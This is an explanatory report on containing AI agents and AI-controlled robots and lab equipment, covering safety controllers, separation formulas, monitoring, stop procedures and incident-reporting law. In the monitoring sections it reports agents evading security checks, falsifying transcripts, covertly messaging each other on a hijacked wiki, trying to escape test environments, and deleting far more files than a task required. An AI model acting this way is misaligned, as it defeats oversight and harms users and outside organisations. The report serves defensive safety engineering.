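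An agent may not notice that it has departed from the plan, so turning the plan into temporary permissions is safer. If a shop owner approves a plan to hide three products, the program that holds the shop's key can accept requests to hide those three and refuse a request to hide any other.

### Which actions should go to a person

People don't have time to review every action that might go wrong, or even every irreversible one. At the invented company, reviewing about 800 irreversible actions a day at two minutes each would take nearly 27 hours. A workable rule has to consider how far an action's effects reach as well as whether it can be undone.

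| | Small reach | Wide reach |
|---|---|---|
| **The company can undo it alone** | Let it run, such as an edit to one product description | Save a copy and use a classifier, such as an edit to 30 pages |
| **The company cannot undo it alone** | Set a fixed cap and use a classifier, such as a $40 refund | Ask a person, such as an email to 5,000 customers |

Fixed rules should block any action the agent never needs to take. Engineers at the self-driving technology company Nuro ban commands that delete whole folders and use the classifier to screen other commands, according to Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production*. One of the engineers switches back to manual approval when the agent's work will reach other teams.

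The company should classify each request by its details as well as by the tool it uses. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of small models that hand difficult steps to larger ones, grades risk this way, so deleting a filtered list gets a lower grade than deleting everything. When judging how much an action affects, the company should also count the agent's recent actions. Otherwise, an agent could email 5,000 customers one at a time without triggering a review. If nobody knows how much an action affects, the company should treat it as affecting a lot.

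If one in 40 of the company's irreversible actions had wide reach, a person would see 20 requests a day, close to the number in Yan's study. Each request should state the effect in plain words, such as "email 5,000 customers about a 20% discount", and show the message itself. If nobody answers, the action should wait. Despite the results of its study, Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

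A company can also check its reviewers the way Anthropic checked its testers, by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that the system won't carry out even if someone approves it. If reviewers approve many of these, the company should give them fewer requests to review or replace their approval with a fixed limit.

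## Limiting robots and laboratory equipment

A person can review each email before a company sends it, but cannot approve each of a robot's movements, because its motors need new commands many times a second. Mistakes can also be more serious, because the average loss L now includes injuries. Rate limits help less, because a single movement can do all the harm.

Delay is also more dangerous when an AI system controls a robot. A coding agent that pauses for ten seconds before its next command usually loses only that time, but a wheeled robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 metres, guided by what its camera showed before the pause. That image may already have been misleading because of dirt on the lens, glare or a reflection.

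### How language models control machines

A language model can control a robot at several levels of detail. It can choose among fixed skills, such as "walk forward", while a separately trained program called a policy works out how the joints should move. It can also write a control program for the robot to run, or directly set the force of each motor.

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches for Anthropic by testing twelve models from five companies, mostly in simulation. The models mostly failed when they controlled the joints themselves, and none got the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to stand up. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model worked. The results would have been worse on a real robot, without those pauses.

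Models did better when they wrote programs. Three Claude models wrote code that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. Trained policies helped most. Models completed between 0% and 5.5% of tasks when they directed a robot arm in a simulated kitchen step by step, and all of them did much better when a trained policy proposed movements that they could accept or change. They still did worse than the policy alone because the models overrode some good proposals.

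Small additions to the setup also improved performance substantially. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten robot-arm tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it got a cursor that identified the object at a chosen point in the image and gave its distance. A company should therefore repeat its safety tests whenever it gives a model a new tool or policy. The models in the study date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

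The researchers also let models steer a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, around an office. No model completed a full loop of the hallways, and the researchers describe two runs that could have caused damage. In one, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had to find a table marked with a large blue X. It saw the table reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door, but somebody stopped the robot before it hit the glass. In the other, Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that a small trash can was out of the way because it appeared to the left of a crosshair on the camera image. The can was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it a couple of metres before the researchers intervened.

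Both models detected the relevant object but misjudged its position. A distance sensor that stopped the robot near any obstacle would probably have prevented the collision with the trash can. The glass door would be harder to avoid because laser sensors can miss clear glass. The robot would also need an ultrasonic sensor or a low speed limit.

### Safety limits in a separate controller

The main principle for machines is to put the safety limits in a separate controller that the model cannot change. The model proposes a movement, and the controller allows it, slows it down or stops it according to simple fixed rules. The controller needs its own sensors. If it relied on the model's description of the room, it would repeat the model's errors, such as treating a glass door as a clear path to a table.

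Engineers can calculate how often such a controller will fail. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency-stop system whose button and controller together have an estimated six dangerous failures per billion hours. The estimate is based on failure data for the components and on how duplicate parts check each other. Nobody can calculate a language model's failure rate from its parts in this way, so by the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 500 million hours without a failure to show the same rate.

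*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the principle was applied in a physics laboratory at Duke University. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote programs to control lasers and electronics in an experiment on trapped ions (charged atoms held in place by electric fields). Every program had to pass through a filter before it reached the equipment.

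1. The filter searches the code for forbidden commands.
2. It runs the code in a simulation on a separate computer and lists every operation the code would carry out.
3. It compares each operation with limits that the operators have set for that device.
4. If everything is within the limits, it issues a single-use permission for exactly that program. If the program uses a device without limits, a person has to decide.

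The agent built a complete set of calibration routines in five stages and needed the operator's advice in only one. The researchers kept the most dangerous equipment away from the agent. The filter rejects any program that uses the device supplying oxygen gas, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms.

The team then attacked its own filter with 1,932 test programs, using the control system of a second laboratory at the University of Maryland. The filter accepted all 631 ordinary calibration programs in the set, so by the 3/n rule it should wrongly reject fewer than 0.5% of similar ones. It also blocked every straightforward attempt to exceed a limit.

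Some disguised code got through. The search for forbidden commands missed unfamiliar ways of writing them, and the simulation did not reproduce every feature of the devices. It also assumed that the light detector always counted zero, so the filter never tested what a program would do if the detector registered light. The limits can also be incomplete. If three lasers shine on the same spot and each has its own power limit, nothing limits their combined power unless an operator thinks to add that rule. A physical limit, such as a power supply that cannot deliver a damaging current, would still hold in all these cases.

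### What the industrial robot standards require

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in February 2025. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself, and *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers its installation and use in a workplace. The standard avoids the popular term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be safe for people to work beside. For example, an arm that is harmless carrying tissues may be dangerous carrying a hot metal bolt.

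The new edition also adds cybersecurity requirements. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, note that it now requires robot makers to consider misuse they could reasonably foresee. For a robot controlled by a language model, that should include wrong commands from the model.

Under the standard, a safety function monitors the robot's speed and stops it if it goes too fast. Mechanical stops or safety software keep the arm within part of its range. A lockable switch selects the operating mode, such as a slow mode for when people work close to the arm. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* gives the example of a switch with a removable key. Access codes are also acceptable, but a physical key suits an AI-controlled robot better because a model might find a code in a file.

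Fences keep people out of the space where the robot moves, and an interlock stops the robot when somebody opens the gate. Where workers need frequent access, a light curtain can replace the gate. It projects a row of light beams across the opening and stops the robot when something breaks a beam. Somebody may still be inside after the gate closes or the beams clear, so the robot must stay stopped until a person deliberately resets it.

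These automatic stops are called protective stops. An emergency stop, the red button that a person presses, only supplements them, because somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button in time. Some stops cut the power immediately, while others brake under power first, which may be gentler on whatever the arm is carrying. Either way, the robot should end in a safe state, where it can remain without hurting anyone.

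The standard also allows people and robots to share a space if the robot either keeps its distance or limits the force of any contact. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives a formula for the highest speed at which contact is still acceptable:

**Maximum speed = (F / √k) × √(1/m_r + 1/m_h)**

F is the highest permitted force, k is the stiffness of the contact, and m_r and m_h are the moving masses of the robot and the body part. The formula comes from setting the collision energy equal to the energy the body part can absorb before the force exceeds F. If F is 150 newtons, k is 50,000 newtons per metre, and the masses are 10 kg and 2.5 kg, the robot may move at up to about 0.47 m/s. If the body part is pressed against a table and can't move away, the m_h term drops out and the limit falls to 0.21 m/s.

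### How far apart people and robots must be

A robot that keeps its distance has to stop before a person can reach it. The distance this requires is called the protective separation distance. ISO moved most of the requirements for shared workspaces from an older specification, ISO/TS 15066, into Part 2 of the standard, which has a mandatory annex on this distance. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the formula from the older specification:

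**Distance = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r**

The person approaches at speed v_h during both the reaction time T_r and the stopping time T_s. The robot moves at speed v_r until it reacts, then travels a further distance S_s while braking. C allows for how far a body part can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and the two Z terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

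Suppose the robot moves at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop, and has a total margin of 0.2 m for the last three terms. The person walks at 1.6 m/s, which *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives as the value to assume when nobody measures their speed. The table compares a safety controller, which reacts in 0.1 seconds, with a language model, which takes 2 seconds.

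| Part of the distance | Controller, 0.1 s | Language model, 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 2.3 = 3.68 m |
| Robot's movement before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 2 = 2.00 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Margin | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 1.09 m | 6.03 m |

Each additional second of reaction time adds 2.6 m. A two-second reaction time is optimistic, since the models that Berman and colleagues tested usually needed 5 to 15 seconds for a turn with images. With those delays, the distance would be 14 to 40 m, more than most workshops have. Something much faster than a model therefore has to stop the robot, although a model can still plan its work.

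The robot can also slow down as someone approaches instead of stopping at 1.09 m. With the same braking power, it could still move at about 0.5 m/s when the person is 0.7 m away, but it would have to be stationary by the time they are 0.36 m away.

These distances are valid only while the inputs stay accurate. A heavier load or worn brakes lengthen the stop, and a dirty sensor makes the measured positions less certain. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes a robot that needs 1.90 m of separation under normal conditions but 2.86 m in worse conditions, when a person 2.0 m away would be 0.86 m too close. The operator should therefore measure the stopping distance with the heaviest load the robot will carry, and repeat the measurement as the robot ages.

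### Laboratory equipment and the Model Hardware Standard

ISO 10218 covers robots in laboratories, but many laboratory machines, such as heaters, pumps and lasers, are not robots. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification for connecting such devices to AI agents. It works with any company's models and any device that software can control.

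Each device gets a driver, a program that translates simple commands into the device's own language. A "read" command might fetch a temperature, and a "write" command might set one. The driver also produces a file for the agent that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. For example, the supplier of a heavy robot arm could limit the speeds and angles at which an AI system may move it, according to TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*.

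An agent can also combine these commands into a script that runs without the model. In one case, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and checked the effect through a camera until it could align the beam. It then wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command. Such a script reacts faster than the model, and people can read and test it before it runs.

The quantum computing company QuEra used this approach for lasers that must stay at an exact frequency. A disturbance can knock a laser off its frequency, and an expert used to need 5 to 10 minutes to restore it. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports that a program written by Claude succeeded in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%) and took no more than about 14 seconds. It never falsely reported success. A problem with the test equipment caused all five failures, so the failure rate elsewhere will depend on how often that problem arises.

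The 99.3% measures how reliably the finished program restores the laser, not how safely Claude behaved while developing the program or whether the limits would have stopped a dangerous command. Lasers are also a forgiving test, because the agent can usually reverse a bad setting. In a separate project, Claude tried about 12,500 settings to make the laser steadier and reversed every one that made it lose its frequency.

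At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude ran a test that measures the amount of protein in a sample. Some samples foamed and caused errors, which Claude mistook for software faults until researchers guided it to the physical cause. An agent that makes this mistake may keep changing its code and repeating the test, using up more of the sample each time. A fixed limit on retries would protect the rest of the sample even if the agent never found the cause.

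### What Anthropic has not yet shown about safety

Anthropic's announcement includes no safety test of MHS like the attacks Wang and colleagues made on their own filter. The company plans to develop safety evaluations with its partners during the preview and publish what it learns when it makes the standard open source. It is also working on a plan for physical safety.

QuEra writes that MHS enforces limits, interlocks and emergency stops "independent of the model", which is the right design. But a limit in a driver only affects commands that go through it. If the agent can also run ordinary commands on the same computer, it might contact the device directly or edit the driver. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no details of how MHS protects drivers from tampering, restricts each agent's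 permissions or records its commands. It might be sensible for a laboratory to give a new agent only read access at first, but the laboratory would have to check whether MHS can enforce this.

People can write the device information themselves or let an AI agent interview them about their equipment. If this information includes safety limits, a person should check the numbers against the manual and store them where the operating agent can't change them. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* that Anthropic wants manufacturers to sell devices with MHS already installed. Many buyers would then rely on the manufacturer's default limits.

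European law may settle some of these questions. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers safety functions based on AI. TNW suggests that an MHS file limiting a robot arm's speed could count as a regulated safety component. That seems plausible if people's safety depends on the file, but less so if a certified controller protects them anyway.

Until there is better evidence, a laboratory should treat the limits in MHS as an additional layer of protection and keep independent protection on each device. It also has to choose a safe state for each device, because switching everything off can be dangerous.

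| Device | Protection outside the model | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Heater | A cut-out switch that works at a fixed temperature | Off |
| Pump cooling a chemical reaction | Backup power and a separate flow alarm | Running |
| Robot arm | A light curtain connected to a safety controller | Stopped, still holding its load |
| Sample freezer | A connection that only reads the temperature | Running |
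| Toxic gas valve | No connection to the agent | Closed |

### Homes and public places

ISO 10218 is written for workplaces that are closed to the public and where everyone near the robot is a working adult. It doesn't cover household products or service robots that the public can approach. A seller who puts an industrial arm in a kitchen therefore can't cite the standard as evidence that the arm is safe there.

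A robot in a home can't be fenced off, and keeping it at a distance from people is not much easier. If it had to stop whenever someone came within 1.09 m, it would spend much of its time in a small kitchen standing still. Limiting how hard it can touch or hit people is more practical, but limits meant for working adults may be too high for a small child, whose head may also be level with the robot's arm.

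Much of the protection therefore has to come from the machine's design, through low weight, weak motors, padded surfaces and low speed. Reducing speed is especially effective because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s has one-sixteenth of the energy it would have at 1 m/s.

Berman and colleagues call for ways to let a system affect some objects while blocking it from others. This is difficult with a simple controller, which can measure the weight of a cup but cannot detect whether the tea in it is boiling. Cameras could help, but then the limit would depend on the kind of visual judgement that failed at the glass door. Protecting the object itself is often easier, for instance by locking the medicine cabinet or installing a stove that the robot cannot switch on.

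In a shop or station, the operator can restrict the robot to certain areas and hours, as an operational design domain does for a self-driving car. But strangers don't know the robot's limits. A child may grab its arm or run up behind it, so the robot needs to detect people on every side, and a staff member should be close enough to stop it.

### Humanoid robots

Designers of most industrial safety systems assume that a machine is safe once its power is off. A humanoid robot that loses power while walking falls over and may land on somebody. Its safe state is standing still, which requires working motors, sensors and balancing software. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this problem the fail-passive gap. They wrote in August 2026 that industrial humanoids still had no dedicated safety standard.

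To see how far existing methods could go, researchers set up a Unitree G1 robot to carry small cubes in a partly enclosed space of 3 by 1.5 m. A light curtain guarded the open side. If a person crossed it or pressed the emergency stop, a certified safety controller sent a wireless command telling the robot to stand still. The robot was also designed to stand still if the wireless connection failed, and it could move again only after someone reset the system.

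Engineers can calculate this system's reliability up to the point where the stop command leaves the controller. After that, stopping depends on the robot's balancing software, which runs on an ordinary computer without a safety rating. Stopping is particularly difficult mid-step, when the robot has only one foot on the ground. The researchers therefore do not claim that the complete system meets the safety levels industry normally requires.

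For now, a company that uses a humanoid robot should keep people out of the robot's area while it moves, and leave enough extra space that it won't hit anyone if it falls. If the job doesn't require legs, the company can mount robot arms on a wide wheeled base, which will stay upright when the power goes off.

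## Detecting failures in time and widening access in stages

A light curtain can stop a robot arm within a fraction of a second because it only has to detect a broken beam. Software agents can fail in far more ways, and an agent may continue to do damage until a person or program recognises the failure and the agent is stopped.

### Monitoring during and after a run

The simplest kind of monitoring is to read an agent's records after it has finished. This takes few resources and can reveal problems that show up only across many runs, but it comes too late to prevent damage. It also misses problems in records that nobody reads. A company that reads one run in ten has a 90% chance of missing any single bad run. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

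A real-time monitor follows an agent's work and may be able to stop it. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. After blocking an action, Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent look for another route. That suits everyday coding, but an agent that is trying to escape should not get another attempt.

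Some failures become visible only over many steps. OpenAI built a monitor for long tasks that reviews the whole session for signs that the model is bypassing a limit the user set. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user to review it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a larger monitoring system for the company's own research. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

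Agents can get past monitors too. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Some agents also falsified their transcripts. A company should therefore store its logs where the agent cannot edit them and record network traffic on a separate machine.

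In another case, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI's monitoring.

A correct alert helps only if someone acts on it. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer.

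### How much damage happens before a stop

A simple relation shows when monitoring is fast enough:

**Damage before a stop = rate of damage × time to detect and stop**

The damage also cannot exceed what the agent is able to reach.

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered the post, which is no longer online. The details rest on the developer's account.

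A developer asked Claude to rebuild a test copy of a project so that it could try out repairs without touching the originals. But the copy contained 614 Windows folders that were links to the original files. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the agent followed these links while cleaning up and deleted about 55,550 files, when the task required deleting only about 7,300. A French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, attributes the deletion to a cleanup script the agent had written. The script also destroyed the Git history stored on the same computer, so the developer could not use it to recover the files.

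Ten similar tasks had gone well before this one, but by the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 30%.

The agent deleted about 468 working files a second. If the developer had been watching and stopped the script after ten seconds, it would still have deleted about 4,700 files. An alert after 30 minutes would have arrived 28 minutes after the script finished.

OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes during training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The 30 minutes start when the monitoring system detects suspicious activity, which may be well after the activity began. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An attack could therefore continue for an hour after detection even if staff met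 both targets. Still, pausing by default is an improvement on what happened in June, when staff received an alert and let the evaluation continue.

Some failures can be stopped in time if the response comes within an hour. Much of the intrusion at Hugging Face took place over 13 hours, so stopping it after one hour could have prevented a large part of it. The table compares other cases, two of which are invented.

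| Failure | Speed | Result if staff stop it after an hour | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script deletes working files | 468 files a second | The script finished 58 minutes earlier | A separate backup and a limit on deletions |
| An agent sends a password to a stranger | One request | The stranger has the password | No access to the password, or no outbound traffic |
| Agents post on an abandoned wiki | About 12 posts an hour | About 12 posts | Monitoring |
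| An agent issues false $40 refunds | Six an hour | $240 lost | Monitoring and a spending cap |

Monitoring can limit losses that build up over hours. If the damage takes seconds or a single action, the company has to prevent it or be able to undo it, and injuries have to be prevented because they can't be undone.

A company can also use the relation to set a rate limit. Suppose its staff take two hours to respond at weekends, and it can tolerate 200 wrongly edited records. The agent should then edit no more than 100 records an hour.

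A limit on the total number of deletions can stop a script faster than any person can. If the developer's computer had stopped the script after 8,000 deletions, slightly more than the task required, the script would have run for about 15 seconds and deleted at most 8,000 working files instead of 48,000.

### What a stop has to include

Closing the agent's window may not stop everything it has started. A script can continue without the model, and a subagent may be working on another machine. A complete stop takes several steps:

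1. End the agent's run, along with its subagents, scripts and scheduled jobs.
2. Revoke its credentials, including any that it found or created. Some services accept a revoked token for a while, so staff should check that the old one no longer works.
3. Disconnect its machines from the network but leave them switched on, because turning them off may erase evidence.
4. Cancel emails, payments and other actions that are still waiting to go out.

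The best order for cutting off an agent's access depends on the system. If one program outside the sandbox holds all the agent's keys, staff should turn off that program first, because doing so cuts the agent off at once from the services that require those keys. They may also have to put a machine into a safe state before they disconnect it.

Whoever is on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking for permission. If a manager has to approve the stop, the time it takes to reach the manager adds to the response time.

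Restarting should take longer than stopping. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its most capable models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided separately for each workload whether to resume. By the end of August, Anthropic had restarted most of the training it had paused, but some high-risk environments still needed human review.

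### Widening access in stages

An agent's access can grow as evidence about its behaviour builds up, much as a self-driving car moves from simulation to public roads.

| Stage | What the agent can affect | Evidence needed to go on | Sign to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | Nothing real, because the tools return invented results | It completes typical tasks and stays within its limits when a tool fails or a page contains a prompt injection | It tries to get around a limit |
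| A copy of the live system | A copy that staff can delete | Staff compare the copy before and after, and find only the intended changes | It makes unexplained changes or contacts the live system |
| Read-only access to the live system | Nothing directly, though it could leak what it reads | The actions it proposes match what experienced staff would do | It looks for data that the task doesn't require |
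| A small share of live work | A few customers, within low caps | Staff have checked enough tasks to support an error rate the company can afford | Errors exceed that rate, or one error is severe |
| A larger share | More customers, with higher caps | The same evidence at each new level | The same signs, or reviewers falling behind |

At the first stage, "going back" means changing the agent and starting again. Results from this stage are weaker evidence than results from later stages, because the model may detect that it is in a simulation.

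The second stage is safe only if the copy is complete and separate. The developer who lost 48,218 files was using a test copy, but it contained links to the original files. A virtual machine that shared no folders with the host would have protected the originals.

AI developers sometimes expand training in a similar way. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of one type on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and the model's behaviour.

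### Working out one gate

Suppose a company wants an agent to correct 10,000 customer records a day. Undoing a wrong correction costs $20, and the company accepts an average loss of $200 a day. It can therefore tolerate ten errors a day, or one in 1,000 corrections.

The agent starts with 500 corrections a day, and staff check all of them. If they find no errors in the first six days, or 3,000 corrections, the error rate is probably below one in 1,000 by the 3/n rule.

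This gate often rejects good agents. An agent that makes one error in 10,000 corrections has a 26% chance of making at least one in the first 3,000. The company could instead test the agent on 4,700 corrections, which would take ten days, and allow at most one error. The good agent would then pass 92% of the time, and an agent that makes one error in 1,000 would pass only 5% of the time.

The company should choose its rule before the trial starts. If it begins with the first rule and switches to the second after an error, the worse agent gets two chances to pass, and about 8% of such agents would pass.

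After the agent passes, the company might let it make 2,000 corrections a day. At the highest acceptable error rate, staff who check every correction would find about two errors a day. They would find six or more only about once in 60 days, so six errors in one day would be a reasonable signal to return to 500 corrections a day. The company should also return to 500 immediately after a severe error, such as sending one customer's record to another.

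Checking less of the work also delays the next decision. Staff will have another 4,700 results in three days if they check all 2,000 corrections made each day, but will need 24 days if they check only a tenth of them.

A new model or tool restarts the count, because the evidence applies only to the combination the company tested. A new model may make different mistakes, and a new tool may give old mistakes wider effects. Even a small change can greatly affect the results, as adding a cursor did in the robot-arm tests, and the next change could make them worse.

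The company can save time by replaying recorded tasks on the copy, but the new version should still go through a period of limited live work. The company should also choose a fixed version of the model where the provider allows it, because an automatic update could otherwise replace the version it tested.

### Four tests for a system in use

A buyer or manager can learn a lot about an agent's containment from four practical tests. These tests also show whether people respond, which a check of the sandbox before a run does not.

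1. **Try a forbidden address.** From the place where the agent's commands run, request a harmless website that the agent may not visit. The request should fail, and the person on duty should receive an alert.
2. **Look for stray credentials.** Search every file and setting that the agent can read for passwords, keys and tokens. Then leave a fake key there that triggers an alert if anyone uses it.
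3. **Restore a backup.** Restore it to a separate machine, using an account that the agent cannot access. Note how long this takes and how old the newest record is.
4. **Trigger the stop and time it.** Have the agent start a script that writes a numbered line to a test file every second. Ask the person on duty to stop the agent, and count the lines written after the request.

The fourth result has to be compared with the agent's speed. If the script writes 240 lines before it stops, the stop took four minutes. In that time, an agent limited to 100 edits an hour would change about seven more records, while a script deleting files as fast as the one in September could remove more than 112,000.

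This test is worth running at night or on a weekend, when fewer people are available. The counter measures only the time from the request to the stop, so the company has to add the time its monitors take to notice a problem.

### Who must report a failure, and how fast

When an agent harms people outside the company, those people need to know quickly so they can change passwords or check their records. The new laws on advanced AI also require the companies that develop the models to tell the authorities. This duty doesn't cover a shop whose agent deletes the shop's database, although data protection law or a contract might still require the shop to tell someone.

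| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
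| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, to the state | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines. Developers who sign it, as OpenAI has, agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* describes New York's 72-hour reporting rule as more demanding than Europe's.

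OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but Bastians and Herbosch (2026) warn in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that developers may not have to report similar incidents in future. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, so stolen data might not count. The European Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding.

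It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. An unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the incident was still reportable because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, also took part. OpenAI later reported the wiki incident too. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

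California's law defines reportable incidents more narrowly. The legal research group LawAI explains in *Recommended Amendments to California’s AI Incident Reporting Provisions* that three of the law's four categories apply only after serious harm has occurred. For example, a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that escapes a sandbox and breaks into another company's systems may therefore fit none of the categories. LawAI wants developers to report such an attack whether or not it causes harm.

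That may change. In September, after the summer's incidents, California's governor ordered state officials to recommend a broader definition in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order is also meant to advance the creation of an AI "kill switch", according to *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). In November, the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

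The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been that summer, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

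The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it has only requested information and is assessing the replies. It could eventually fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents that happen during testing.
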